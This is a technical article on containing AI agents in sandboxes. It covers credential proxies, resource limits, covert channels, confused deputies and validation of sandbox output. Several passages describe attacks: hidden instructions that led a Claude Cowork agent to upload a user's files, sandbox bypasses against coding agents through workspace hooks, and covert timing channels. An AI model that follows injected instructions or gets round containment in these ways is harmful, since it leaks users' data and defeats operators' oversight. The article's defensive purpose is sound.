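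Many services don't offer tokens as narrow as an operator would like, but a proxy can add the missing restrictions. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the sandbox holds a credential that works only with Anthropic's Git proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the requested operation, for example to confirm that the agent is updating only the branch it has permission to change. If these checks pass, the proxy attaches the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request. Even a malicious script with full control of the sandbox couldn't use that token to change another branch.

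Some credentials are needed only during setup, such as a password for downloading private packages. Docker Sandboxes can stop supplying them before the agent starts. But packages can run their own scripts during installation, so an attacker who controls a package can still use a setup credential.

Deleting a secret inside a running program is less reliable, because copies may remain in memory. In the worked example, the stranger's script runs in the same Python process that opened the files. If that process had used a password to fetch the spreadsheet, the script might find the password in memory. A separate process should fetch the spreadsheet and exit before the launcher starts Python.

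### A key sent to the wrong server

A proxy that injects credentials must also send each one only to the right place. Docker Sandboxes lets developers install kits, which are packages that set up an agent and list the credentials it needs. When a developer first approves a third-party kit, Docker Sandboxes records which domains may receive each credential. PCQuest reports that Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found a flaw in this system, CVE-2026-136998, which affected versions from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026.

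The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* that a vulnerability in Docker Sandboxes could leak secrets. This was because, on later runs, Docker Sandboxes checked only whether the developer had approved the service, not whether the request was going to an approved domain.

| | Kit at first approval | Kit after a malicious update |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Anthropic key | Anthropic key |
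| Destination | `api.anthropic.com` | The attacker's server |
| Has the developer approved this service? | Yes | Yes |
| Has the developer approved this destination? | Yes | No, but the proxy did not check |
| Result | The proxy adds the key | The proxy adds the key |

The isolation boundary held and the key never entered the sandbox, but the proxy sent the key to the attacker. The log recorded a permitted connection but not that the proxy had added a key, so an administrator would have had little reason to investigate. The flaw affected the built-in connections to 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, although PCQuest found no confirmation that attackers had widely exploited it.

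Version 0.55.0 checks the approved destinations each time it adds a credential, and treats an approval that lists no destinations as no approval. Any such proxy should follow this rule. On every request, it should look up the credential and destination as a pair in a record that neither the agent nor the kit can change. It should also log which credential it added.

### Limits on memory, time and storage

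A script with no network and no credentials can still use up the machine's resources. Linux control groups (cgroups) cap the combined resource use of a set of processes, while older Linux resource limits apply mostly to each process separately. Neither measures how long a job has been running, so the launcher needs a timer for that.

Suppose the sales spreadsheet is 20 MB, and an ordinary analysis takes ten seconds and 400 MB of memory. An operator could then set these limits:

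| Resource | Limit | Enforced by | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1 GB in total | Control group | The kernel kills a process in the group |
| Processes and threads | 32 in total | Control group | The script cannot start another |
| Processor share | One core in total | Control group | The script runs more slowly |
| Processor time | 60 seconds per process | Resource limit | The kernel kills the process |
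| File size | 20 MB per file | Resource limit | The write fails |
| Storage | 200 MB in total | Size of the output volume | The write fails |
| Wall-clock time | 120 seconds | Launcher | The launcher kills every process in the group |

The values leave generous room for larger spreadsheets and slow days. An operator could tighten them after measuring a few weeks of real jobs.

Several limits are necessary because each one misses some cases. A script that sleeps uses almost no processor time, so only the wall-clock limit stops it. Each new process starts with a fresh allowance of processor time, so 32 processes could use 32 minutes between them. The limits of one core and 120 seconds reduce that total to two minutes. The limit on file size doesn't stop a script from writing thousands of small files, but the fixed size of the volume does. When the time runs out, the launcher has to kill the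 whole process group, because the script may have left processes running in the background.

Cloud services set similar limits on whole sandboxes. Docker allows sandbox lifetimes between 15 seconds and 24 hours. Use of paid services can also be limited, for example by capping how many requests the proxy forwards in one job.

### Control groups or a supervisor?

Setting up a control group normally requires an administrator or the system's service manager. Wang and Zheng wanted Sandlock to work without either, so its supervisor tracks most resource use itself.

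| Resource | Control group | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Counts the memory that processes actually use | Counts the address space they request |
| Processes | Counts processes and threads | Counts processes only |
| Processor share | The kernel withholds processor time | The supervisor repeatedly pauses and resumes the processes |

Sandlock counts the address space a program requests, which is an upper bound on the memory those requests can use. But many programs reserve far more than they use, so a limit low enough to protect the machine may stop a legitimate analysis. The count also misses growth in the program's main stack, which holds temporary data and can grow without a system call. A separate kernel limit has to cover that growth.

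Wang and Zheng consider their limits sufficient for faulty code and recommend control groups against an attacker who tries to exhaust the kernel's memory. Control groups are the better choice in the spreadsheet case because the attacker may choose every instruction. A virtual machine with fixed memory and a fixed number of processor cores also works well.

### Lampson's confinement problem

A program that stays within all these limits may still be able to send information out. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how a customer could let someone else's program process confidential data without the data leaking to the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file that the owner can read. Less obviously, it could hide data in the customer's bill, much as a script could hide data in a valid report. It could also vary how heavily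 it used the machine, and another program could detect the changes. Lampson called routes of this last kind, which nobody designed for communication, covert channels.

Suppose the stranger rents space on the same server as the company's sandbox and runs a program there. The script keeps the processor busy for a tenth of a second to send a 1 and idles for a tenth of a second to send a 0. The stranger's program times its own work and detects a 1 when that work slows down. At ten bits per second, the script could send a 256-bit key in 26 seconds, but the 20 MB spreadsheet would take about six months. The 120-second limit would cut the script off after 150 bytes. Channels through parts of the processor, such as shared caches, can be much faster.

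A cap on processor use doesn't close the channel, because the script can vary its use below the cap. Lampson's remedy was to let the customer fix the program's effect on the system in advance. An operator could reserve a core and a share of memory for the sandbox, whether or not the script uses them, and always release the results after exactly two minutes. That wastes capacity and makes every employee wait as long as the slowest job. It is simpler to run the sandbox on a machine with no other customers, where no neighbouring program can receive the signal.

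Lampson also argued that if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined too. In the Vercel case, for example, the sandbox limited the code's own connections, but the approved server could still contact anyone.

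## How can output from a sandbox cause harm outside it?

Even a script with no network, no credentials and tight resource limits has to return results. In the spreadsheet case, the stranger's code may have chosen every byte of the summary, the chart and the reusable script. The reusable script could then cause harm in four steps:

1. Sandboxed code writes something it has permission to write. Here, it saves the script in the output directory.
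2. A consumer reads it. Next month, the employee opens the script on an office computer.
3. The consumer gives it a meaning. The computer's Python interpreter treats the text as instructions.
4. The consumer acts with its own, greater authority. The instructions run with the employee's permissions, so they can read the employee's files and use the office network.

The system-call filter, the proxy and the control group restrict only processes inside the sandbox, so they have no effect on the employee's interpreter.

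### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority can induce to misuse its authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the idea with an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging messages. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging messages, the compiler overwrote the records.

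Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler wrote statistics with the operators' permission and debugging messages with the user's, but it could not specify to the operating system which permission to use for each file.

Hardy looked for a rule for the compiler to check file names and found none that worked. Users sometimes had good reasons to write to other directories, and the system directory's name didn't exist yet when programmers wrote that part of the compiler. Someone would also have had to update any list of sensitive files whenever a new one appeared. A list of protected paths in an agent's workspace has the same weakness, because installing a new editor extension may make another file name dangerous.

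Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. The user would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without a capability for the billing records could not have sent the messages there. In the spreadsheet case, the company could likewise run the reusable script with access to only next month's spreadsheet and an output directory. The script might still produce false figures, but it couldn't read the employee's other files.

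Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will create many confused deputies and recommends capabilities for them too. An agent is a likely confused deputy because it reads text from strangers while holding its user's permissions.

### What consumers assume about output

The table lists six kinds of output and the assumption that an attacker can exploit in each.

| Output | Consumer | Assumption |
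|---|---|---|
| Serialized object | A program that loads it | Loading data does not run code |
| Project settings | An editor, build tool or coding agent | Someone the user trusts wrote them |
| Displayed text | A terminal, web browser or spreadsheet program | The text is only for reading |
| Text returned to the model | The agent's language model | The text contains results, not instructions |
| Generated code | Reviewers, build servers and users | The reviewers understood what they approved |
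| Exit codes and test results | An automated build system | The result reflects what happened |

Serialization turns an object in a program's memory into bytes that another program can load. JSON stores only values, but Python's pickle format can also store function calls, which run when a program loads the file. If the host application accepted the summary as a pickled pandas table, the stranger's code could run inside the host before the host had checked any of the figures. That code could then use the keys and connections that the operator had kept out of the sandbox.

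Project settings can specify which interpreter an editor uses and define hooks, commands that run automatically after particular events. NVIDIA warns that hooks often run outside the sandbox, and that a malicious hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository. It recommends never allowing agents to change such settings, even with the user's approval.

Some settings have taken effect before the user could decide anything. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes three reports, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, of Claude Code running code from a project the user had not yet agreed to trust. In one case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup and ran a hook from them before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays reading project settings until the user agrees. The delay protects a developer who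 opens a stranger's project, but write protection is needed to stop sandboxed code from adding a hook to a folder the user already trusts.

Programs that display output may treat parts of it as instructions. Terminals interpret certain character sequences as commands to move the cursor, change colours or erase lines, so a script could print a warning and then erase it before the employee saw it. A browser may run scripts that an application copies into a web page along with ordinary text, and a chart in the SVG image format can contain scripts too. Spreadsheet programs treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, and some formulas can contact a server. If the employee opened the results as a spreadsheet, a cell that should hold a customer's name could instead hold a formula that sends nearby figures to the stranger.

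The model reads the script's output before choosing its next action, and it often has tools the script lacks. In the spreadsheet case, the printed text might include an instruction to email the figures to the stranger. If the model has an email tool and follows the instruction, the figures leave by a route the sandbox's network limits don't cover. Anthropic favours inspecting tool results before the model reads them, because afterwards the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

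Text can also reach a model long after the sandbox has closed, through saved memory or a workspace that the agent reads each time it starts. When several agents work together, the main agent may trust another agent's summary more than the raw output behind it. Operators may not know which agents will read a given text. After a security exercise in February 2026, Anthropic's staff shared a working malicious prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent read it.

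Generated code may pass through review and an automated build before it runs on a company's servers or its customers' machines, where it can have far more authority than it had in the sandbox. A reviewer might confirm that a change does what someone requested but miss something else it does. NVIDIA's guidance leaves users to deal with manipulated output, so a team that followed all of it would still need its own way to review code.

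An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and zero usually means success. Some build systems accept a change automatically if its test run returns zero. The code under test may be able to influence that number, so a zero doesn't prove that the tests passed.

### Misleading a program through return values

Researchers faced the same problem in reverse in the 2000s, when they tried to protect a trusted application from an untrusted kernel. Overshadow encrypted the application's memory whenever the kernel was running, so that the kernel couldn't read it or change it undetected. But the application still had to use the values that the kernel returned from system calls. Checkoway and Shacham's *Iago Attacks* (2013), named after the manipulator in *Othello*, showed that a malicious kernel could take control of an application by choosing those values carefully, even if the application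 did nothing except request memory.

One of their attacks used process numbers. The web server Apache needed fresh random values to stop anyone from replaying a recorded connection. Its processes started with identical random data, so each mixed in the time and its own process number to get different values. A malicious kernel could give two processes the same number and time. It could then replay a customer's connection to the second process, and a single payment might go through twice.

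A check on the process number would not have caught this, because kernels reuse process numbers and the value was valid. It was harmful only because Apache relied on the number being different each time. A check on an agent's output can fail in the same way if it tests only whether a value is well formed, and not whether the value is safe for how the consumer will use it.

Checkoway and Shacham ran their attacks on a modified Linux kernel, without Overshadow's protections, and did not claim to have broken Overshadow. They doubted that checking a kernel's return values would always be much easier than computing them. For example, a supervisor that checks memory management might need to understand all of the kernel's memory-management algorithms and data. They suggested protecting small programs written for the purpose instead of ordinary applications. The same advice suits agents, since a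 small host application that accepts three numbers is much easier to secure than a code editor that accepts a whole directory.

### Flaws between the parts of a program

Developers can also divide one application into compartments, so that a bug in its image library, for instance, doesn't expose everything else. But programmers wrote the rest of the application to trust that library. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) treats the resulting flaws as a kind of confused-deputy problem and tests how common they are.

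Their tool, ConfFuzz, runs an ordinary application and simulates an attack by one of its components:

1. It finds the functions and shared data through which the component communicates with the rest of the application.
2. As the application runs, it alters the values that cross this interface, for example by replacing a length with a huge number.
3. A second tool detects when the application uses memory incorrectly.
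4. ConfFuzz discards duplicate crashes, then looks for the smallest set of changes that reproduces each remaining one.

The researchers applied ConfFuzz to 25 applications and 36 interfaces, combined into 39 scenarios. It identified 629 distinct flaws from 15,371 crashes, and only three scenarios had none. In 379 of the flaws, an untrusted component attacked the software that called it, as sandboxed code might attack a consumer. In the other 250, the rest of the application attacked a component meant to protect something valuable, such as encryption keys.

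The number of functions in an interface didn't predict the number of flaws. In one scenario, Apache's interface for add-on modules had a single function but 71 flaws, because Apache passes each module a record with more than 75 fields, many of which point to other data inside Apache. When the researchers treated only the library inside that module as untrusted, they found 5.5 times fewer flaws. An agent's workspace is more like the module's interface than the library's, since it may contain thousands of files that many different tools interpret. A JSON summary with a few named numbers gives an attacker much less to exploit.

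In the three scenarios without flaws, the application sent data to an untrusted component, such as a logging library, and used nothing it returned. An agent that analyses a spreadsheet has to return something, but the operator can still limit what they accept.

Bad data sometimes harms a consumer other than the one that first receives it. In a third of the scenarios with an untrusted library or module, ConfFuzz crashed more than one other component, often because the first recipient had passed the data on. For example, the download tool curl forwarded corrupted data from its web-protocol library to its encryption library, although the two libraries never communicate directly. In the spreadsheet case, the host application might safely store the summary and then pass it to a reporting tool that displays it as a web page.

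These counts don't show how many flaws exist in agent products. Most of the interfaces in the study were not security boundaries in normal use of the applications, and only 16 of the 39 scenarios had appeared in earlier proposals for dividing software. ConfFuzz also looks for memory errors, whereas the consumers of an agent's output mostly read files and text. However, it finds only some of the flaws at an interface, and it did find one, about ten years old, in a boundary that people rely on. The web server Nginx separates the worker processes that handle requests from a more privileged master process, and a compromised worker could corrupt the master's memory, though the effect was small.

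Lefeuvre and colleagues conclude that developers often have to redesign an interface because adding a few checks is not enough. In one scenario, they isolated the code that handles encryption keys in the OpenSSL library. The rest of the application could still specify which memory that code would encrypt, including the key itself. They propose that the protected code track where it stores valid keys and refuse requests that touch those locations.

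### How vendors responded to the July 2026 findings

Current coding agents have the same weakness. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported in July that Pillar Security had got past the boundaries of Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity, almost always without breaking the sandbox itself.

Cursor fixed the flaws in its editor, and OpenAI fixed one in Codex and paid the researchers a bounty for a high-severity bug. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the attacks difficult. An attacker would have to deceive the user or persuade them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google patched neither flaw. Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned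 repository is the everyday risk that coding agents introduce.

Pillar has the better argument. Google's reasoning is about how often an attack will succeed from start to finish, which matters to a company that has to prioritize many reports. But a sandbox exists for cases where injected instructions have already reached the agent, so the difficulty of getting them there is a poor reason to leave gaps in the sandbox. Many developers also routinely open unfamiliar repositories, for instance to review a proposed change.

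### Did the code escape?

People disagree about whether to call these cases escapes, and the public record of one Cursor flaw supports both answers. Cursor ran hook commands from a workspace's settings file without asking the user for approval. The record's title, shown in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), describes a "sandbox escape". INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies the flaw as code injection, which is a weakness in the program that runs the code. The severity score of 8.5 out of 10 reflects damage to the vulnerable system and none to any other.

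One argument that the boundary held is that the sandboxed code wrote only where it had permission. On this view, the fault lies in the consumer, which ran what was written there, so the consumer's developers should fix it. gVisor's policy treats directories that an operator shares with the sandbox in much the same way. A fix in the consumer also protects people who copy a malicious repository without using an agent, which no sandbox can do. And sandbox developers can't know every program that may read the sandbox's output.

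Pillar Security's *The Hook Was Already in the Workspace* takes the opposing view that a sandbox boundary is in the wrong place if it ignores the programs that use the sandbox's output. It argues that the test should be whether anything outside the sandbox will later trust a file enough to execute it. If so, the agent's vendor should fix the flaw, either by protecting the file from changes or by running the tools that read it under the agent's own restrictions. Cohen and colleagues add that most of these tools are older than coding agents. Their developers could reasonably assume that a person had written or reviewed a project's settings, and changing every such tool would take years.

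Pillar sells software that tracks which programs use the files an agent writes, so it benefits from a broad definition of the boundary. Cohen and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that an agent was never sandboxed if it can write the future inputs of other systems. By that definition, almost no useful agent would count as sandboxed, not even one whose only output is a number for another program.

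The choice of view changes who has to act, though not in every case.

| Case | Who acts if the consumer was at fault | Who acts if the boundary was in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| The host application runs code while loading a serialized summary | Its developers stop loading that format | The same developers restrict what the sandbox can return |
| An editor runs a hook that the agent wrote | The editor's developers require approval | The agent's vendor protects the settings file |
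| The employee runs the reusable script next month | The employee has someone review it first | The company provides a sandbox for running it |

Cursor makes both the editor and the agent, so it had to fix its flaw whichever was at fault. When different companies make them, each can leave the problem to the other. The agent's vendor can usually deal better with tools that read the workspace automatically, because it decides which directories the agent can change and can test common tools against them. The vendor can't control a script that an employee copies to another computer, so the employer has to set rules for that.

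Output from a sandbox can cause harm even when its consumer works correctly. Anthropic describes a case involving Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in which a malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's own service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The network limits allowed the connection because Cowork needs that service to function, and the service correctly accepted the upload because the key was valid. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. Anthropic then changed the sandbox's boundary by adding a proxy that rejects any request to the service without the sandbox's own session token.

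## How is output validated before another system uses it?

In the spreadsheet case, suppose the host application needs two files from the sandbox, a summary and a chart. The summary must contain only a label for the sales trend, the number of late orders and a short note. The host can check the output in seven steps.

| Step | In the spreadsheet case | Attack it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the output | Kill the script's processes, then read its files | The script changes a file after the check |
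| Cap size and count | Accept two files, with at most 2,000 bytes for the summary | The output fills the host's memory or floods people with messages |
| Reject links and outside paths | Accept only ordinary files with the expected names | The host reads or overwrites its own files on the script's behalf |
| Accept only formats without code | JSON for the summary, PNG for the chart | Loading a file runs the attacker's code |
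| Parse into a fixed structure | Build a new record with three fields | Extra or ambiguous content reaches a later program |
| Check ranges and references | Late orders must be between 0 and 1,000 | A well-formed value causes an error or points to someone else's data |
| Encode for the destination | Convert special characters before showing the note on a web page | Text turns into a script, formula or database command |

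The first four steps mostly protect the program that does the checking, and the last three protect the programs that use the result.

### Fixing, counting and locating the files

If the script is still running, it can replace a file after the host checks it but before another system uses it, which is another TOCTOU race. The host should therefore kill every process in the sandbox before reading the output. If the sandbox has to keep running, the host can copy the output to a directory the sandbox can't change and check the copy.

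GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that runs AI agents on software repositories, lets an agent read the repository but puts its proposed changes in a buffer. GitHub processes the buffer only after the agent exits, according to its *Under the hood* (2026). If someone cancels a run while the buffer is uploading, GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) forbids processing the partial upload.

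The specification also limits each comment to 65,536 characters, 50 links and 10 mentions of other users. Each mention sends a notification, so without the last limit a hijacked agent could spam a whole company. Repository owners can limit the number of operations too, for example to three proposed code changes. These limits apply to each run separately, so an attacker who can start 20 runs gets 20 times the allowance. For compressed files, a size limit has to apply to the expanded size, because a small archive can expand until it fills a disk.

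Links are dangerous because the host follows them with its own permissions. The script could create a symbolic link called `chart.png` that points to the location of a private key on the host. The link leads nowhere inside the sandbox, but if the host application follows it while collecting the chart, the application may attach the key to an email. File names containing `../`, which means the parent directory, can also lead out of the output directory. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in OWASP's list of security risks in applications built on language models, includes this among the results of trusting a model's output.

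The safest rule is for the host to choose the file names. For example, it might open only `summary.json` and `chart.png`, and reject either one if it is a link. A program that copies the output has to check sizes and links as it copies, because an oversized file or a link can do harm during the copy.

### Formats that cannot carry code

Python's *pickle* format can run functions as it loads, and its official documentation tells developers, "Only unpickle data you trust." The documentation suggests signing data with a secret key to detect tampering, or using a safer format such as JSON for untrusted data. Only JSON helps in the spreadsheet case, because the attacker may have written the file in the first place. A signature added inside the sandbox would show only that nobody had changed the file since it was signed.

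OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, advises developers to sign data that crosses trust boundaries. After validating a record, the host could sign it so that a reporting tool can recognise it as checked.

Developers can also restrict which functions and classes a pickle file may load, but they then have to be sure that nothing on the permitted list is dangerous. JSON needs no such list. It represents only a few basic types, so a pandas table would lose some detail. This limitation hardly matters for a label, a number and a note, but it matters more for an agent that trains models. Several machine-learning file formats include pickle, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software.

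For the chart, PNG is safer than SVG, which can contain scripts. The host should decode the file to confirm its format, because the sandboxed code can give any file a name ending in `.png`. Better still, the host could draw the chart itself from a few numbers.

No format can make the reusable script safe, because its purpose is to be code. It needs the protections for files described further on.

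### Parsing into a fixed structure

*Parse, don't validate* (King, 2019) compares two functions that both reject an empty list. When the list passes, the first returns nothing, while the second returns it as a new type that can't be empty. The new type preserves the result of the check, so any function that needs a non-empty list can require that type, and the program then won't compile if a programmer forgets the check. King calls the second function a parser, meaning one that turns loosely structured input into more structured output, or fails.

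A parser for the spreadsheet summary could work like this:

```
read summary.json, refusing more than 2,000 bytes
parse it as JSON, refusing repeated field names
require exactly three fields: trend, late_orders and note

trend:        "rising", "steady", "falling" or "unclear"
late_orders:  a whole number from 0 to 1,000
note:         at most 200 characters, all from a permitted set of 64

if anything fails, reject the whole file
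otherwise build a new Summary from the three values
```

The host passes on the new `Summary` and discards the original file, because two programs might interpret the same file differently. If a JSON file contains `late_orders` twice, some parsers keep the first value and others the last. If the host checked the first value and forwarded the file, a reporting tool could read the last value, which nobody had checked. King similarly advises choosing a data structure that can't hold duplicates, because a programmer can easily forget to call a separate function that looks for them.

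Rejecting the whole file also prevents the host from acting on part of it. King quotes a 2016 paper, *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, on "shotgun parsing", in which programmers scatter checks throughout the code that uses the data, "throwing a cloud of checks at the input". A program written this way may send the sales team an email about a falling trend, which it can't take back, before discovering that the number of late orders is invalid.

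GitHub's system is more lenient. Each line of an agent's output is a JSON object that requests one operation. The specification requires the system to skip malformed lines and process the others, and if one operation fails, the rest still go ahead. This makes sense for unrelated comments, but if an agent tried to open a replacement issue and close the old one, GitHub could reject the first request and carry out the second.

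### Checking values and encoding text

A simple range check can miss invalid values. Python's JSON parser accepts NaN ("not a number"), which is neither less than nor greater than any number, so a rule that rejects numbers below 0 or above 1,000 lets it through. Checking first that the value is a whole number prevents this.

Some values are valid only in relation to others. GitHub checks that a comment's line range starts before it ends, and that the owner has approved any other repository an operation targets. If the spreadsheet summary names a customer, the host should confirm that the customer appears in the employee's spreadsheet. Otherwise the script could make the reporting tool add another customer's records to the report.

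Encoding changes text so that the receiving program displays or stores it without treating it as instructions. In HTML, for instance, `&lt;` makes a browser show a `<` sign instead of starting a tag. For databases, OWASP recommends parameterized queries, which keep values separate from the command so that they can't alter it. The right encoding depends on the destination. HTML encoding doesn't stop a spreadsheet from treating a leading equals sign as the start of a formula, so the host should store the text unencoded and encode it for each destination when sending it.

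If the 64 permitted characters in the note are the upper- and lower-case letters, the ten digits, the space and the full stop, the note can't contain a tag, a quotation mark, a formula or a terminal command sequence. Encoding is still worthwhile because someone will eventually permit more characters, such as the apostrophe in O'Brien. Even the original set permits web addresses such as `rates.example`, which some chat programs turn into links.

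Comments on GitHub need formatting, so GitHub can't restrict them this tightly. It removes a few dangerous HTML tags using a denylist, which misses any dangerous tag not listed. If the owner has listed permitted domains, GitHub also replaces links and images from any others. Images need the same care as links because a reader's program may fetch them automatically, and the address it requests can carry data to the attacker's server. GitHub leaves code blocks unchanged. A browser will only display them, but another agent may read instructions there and follow them.

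No encoding reliably protects a language model from injected instructions. An instruction such as "Send this file to the supplier" uses only permitted characters and is short enough to fit in a text note. If a summary containing such a note goes back to a model with an email tool, the host should leave the note out.

### Protecting the validator

The validator reads whatever the attacker wrote, so a bug in it could give the attacker access outside the sandbox. A parser for a three-field JSON file is small enough to review carefully, but an image decoder is much larger. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen et al., 2020) notes that exploitable flaws in such libraries are fairly common even after years of scrutiny. A decoder needs very little access to do its job, so the host can run it in a separate sandbox that returns only pixels. An attacker who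 takes over the decoder can then do little more than change the picture.

GitHub checks requests in two places. A gateway running beside the agent checks each request and responds immediately, so the agent can shorten an overlong comment and try again. An attacker who controls the agent's environment might bypass the gateway and write directly to the buffer, so the specification requires a separate job, which the agent can't access, to repeat the checks before changing the repository.

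That job also has permission to write to the repository, so a flaw in its text-cleaning code could let an attacker use that permission. GitHub limits the damage by giving each job only the permissions it needs, so a job that creates issues can't change code. A stricter design would clean the text in a program with no credentials and pass only the cleaned result to the program that has them.

### How RLBox makes the compiler demand a check

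Firefox uses dozens of third-party libraries to decode images, sound and fonts. Narayan and colleagues wanted to run these libraries in sandboxes, but Firefox's code used whatever they returned without checking it. When the researchers tried to add checks by hand, they missed many places that needed one, so they built RLBox, a C++ framework, to find those places automatically.

RLBox gives every value from a sandboxed library a type called tainted. If the JPEG library returns a number, Firefox receives a tainted number. Firefox can store the number or add to it, and the result is tainted too. Code that uses the number to decide what Firefox does next won't compile until a programmer supplies a validator, a short function that checks the value and returns an ordinary number. The tainted type takes up no extra memory because it exists only for the compiler.

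RLBox automatically checks that pointers from the sandboxed library lead only to the sandbox's own memory. The library can change some data in memory at any time, so RLBox requires the programmer to use a validator that copies the data before checking it. The programmer can freeze values that Firefox reads repeatedly. RLBox then keeps a copy of each frozen value and confirms on each use that the original still matches.

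The programmer still has to decide what to check. When Firefox decodes a JPEG, it uses a row number from the library to work out where in memory to put the next row of pixels. Narayan and colleagues describe two possible checks:

- Confirm that the calculated position leaves room for a whole row inside Firefox's image buffer.
- Confirm that the row number is no greater than the image's height, as the library's documentation promises.

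The first check is probably more robust because it tests exactly what Firefox needs. The second is safe only if the rest of the calculation is correct.

RLBox identified 100 places across six libraries that needed validation. Programmers covered them with 35 different validators, whose average length ranged from two to four lines depending on the library. Adapting a library took a little over two days on average and added about 180 lines of code. Narayan and colleagues found writing the validators the hardest part, because it requires understanding what each value means.

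The overhead was measured on 11 websites with two kinds of sandbox. One kept the library inside Firefox's process and restricted which memory it could use, and the other ran the library in a separate process.

| Cost | Sandbox in the same process | Sandbox in a separate process |
|---|---|---|
| Extra page-loading time | 3% | 13% |
| Extra peak memory | 25% | 18% |

Almost all of this came from the sandboxes. When decoding images, RLBox's own checks added less than 1%. The separate process was this fast only because it had a processor core to itself and checked constantly for new work. A simpler version increased page-loading time by 167%.

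Mozilla first shipped RLBox in Firefox 74 for Linux and Firefox 75 for Mac, to isolate a font library called libGraphite. The library's code ran 85% slower, but Narayan and colleagues say users wouldn't notice, because page load time depends far more on network delays and large media files.

RLBox can ensure that a validator exists, but not that it is correct. Programmers can also remove the tainted type without any check. Narayan and colleagues did this to avoid copying decoded pixels, which Firefox only has to display.

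The same technique would work in an agent's host application. If every value from the sandbox had the type `Untrusted`, and only the parser could turn it into a `Summary`, a programmer couldn't forget to call the parser. Python doesn't enforce such types when a program runs, but a type checker can report mistakes beforehand.

### Files that other programs will read

A coding agent may return hundreds of source files, which a host can't reduce to three fields. Developers can protect the programs that use these files in four other ways.

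| Measure | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protected paths | Harmful code in a file that nobody listed | People must edit the listed files themselves |
| Running consumers under the same restrictions | Harm within the workspace, or after someone copies a file elsewhere | The editor loses access to keys and other projects |
| Recording who wrote each file | A consumer ignores the record | Every consumer has to check it |
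| Holding writes for review | The reviewer misses something | The reviewer's time |

Protected paths are the most direct measure. NVIDIA considers them mandatory for configuration files inside and outside the workspace. Outside it, the startup file `~/.zshrc` runs whenever the user opens a terminal with the zsh shell, and a changed `~/.gitconfig` can redirect data to an attacker's server. As with other limits on running code, the operating system has to enforce the protection. The protection also has to cover files that don't exist yet, since an editor may load a settings file as soon as one appears, and it must stop the script from moving the directory and creating another with the same name.

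Protected paths usually come from a list of dangerous file names, which goes out of date as people install new tools. A check can also miss a name that is on the list. On computers that ignore capitalization, `.VSCode` and `.vscode` are the same directory, but a case-sensitive comparison will match only one of them. A more basic problem is that the list can't include build scripts and tests, which also run code, because a coding agent often has to edit them to do its job.

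Allowing the agent to write only to listed directories avoids part of the problem. GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the runner machine's files, so it can use the installed compilers without altering them, and hides selected directories by covering them with empty ones. The workspace still has to be writable.

Programs that use the output can run under the same restrictions as the code that produced it, which requires no list. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the entire code editor, along with its hooks, extensions and tool servers, and running them under a separate user account where possible. If sandboxed code then writes a malicious hook, the hook runs with roughly the access the code already had. This is the best protection for the reusable script, which needs little access. It is less convenient for a developer, who also uses the editor to sign in to servers and publish code.

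Records of who wrote a file help when trusted and untrusted work share storage. GitHub's agents can keep notes between runs, so an agent answering a stranger's question could save instructions that a more trusted run reads later. To prevent this, GitHub's specification gives each run one of four trust levels:

- **merged**, for content that has passed review and joined the main code
- **approved**, for proposed changes that a reviewer has accepted
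- **unapproved**, for proposed changes still awaiting approval
- **none**, for runs without a trust policy

A run can read notes from its own trust level or a more trusted one, but not from a less trusted one. The name of each set of stored notes includes its trust level and a short fingerprint of the policy, so notes saved under an old policy don't carry over when the policy changes. Software outside the agent's control has to assign the level, because malicious code would assign itself the highest one.

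The specification imports notes from before this system existed at "merged", the highest level of trust, although nobody recorded who wrote them. Any instructions an attacker had already planted would therefore gain that trust. Treating old notes as "none" would be safer, but trusted runs would have to start afresh.

### Holding writes until someone approves them

Sandlock can capture a script's file changes instead of applying them. Its supervisor redirects each write to a separate directory, and the script reads a combined view of the original files and its own changes. When the script finishes, the host can commit the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. A preview mode lists what would change. In the spreadsheet case, the employee should see three new files, so a fourth file that alters an editor's settings would stand out.

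A second version captures the changes with a file system called BranchFS. This avoids calling the supervisor for every file operation and can also limit how much storage a script uses.

Human review works well for three files, but installing a package may add thousands, which nobody will read. Reviewers should probably save their attention for files that will run outside the sandbox.

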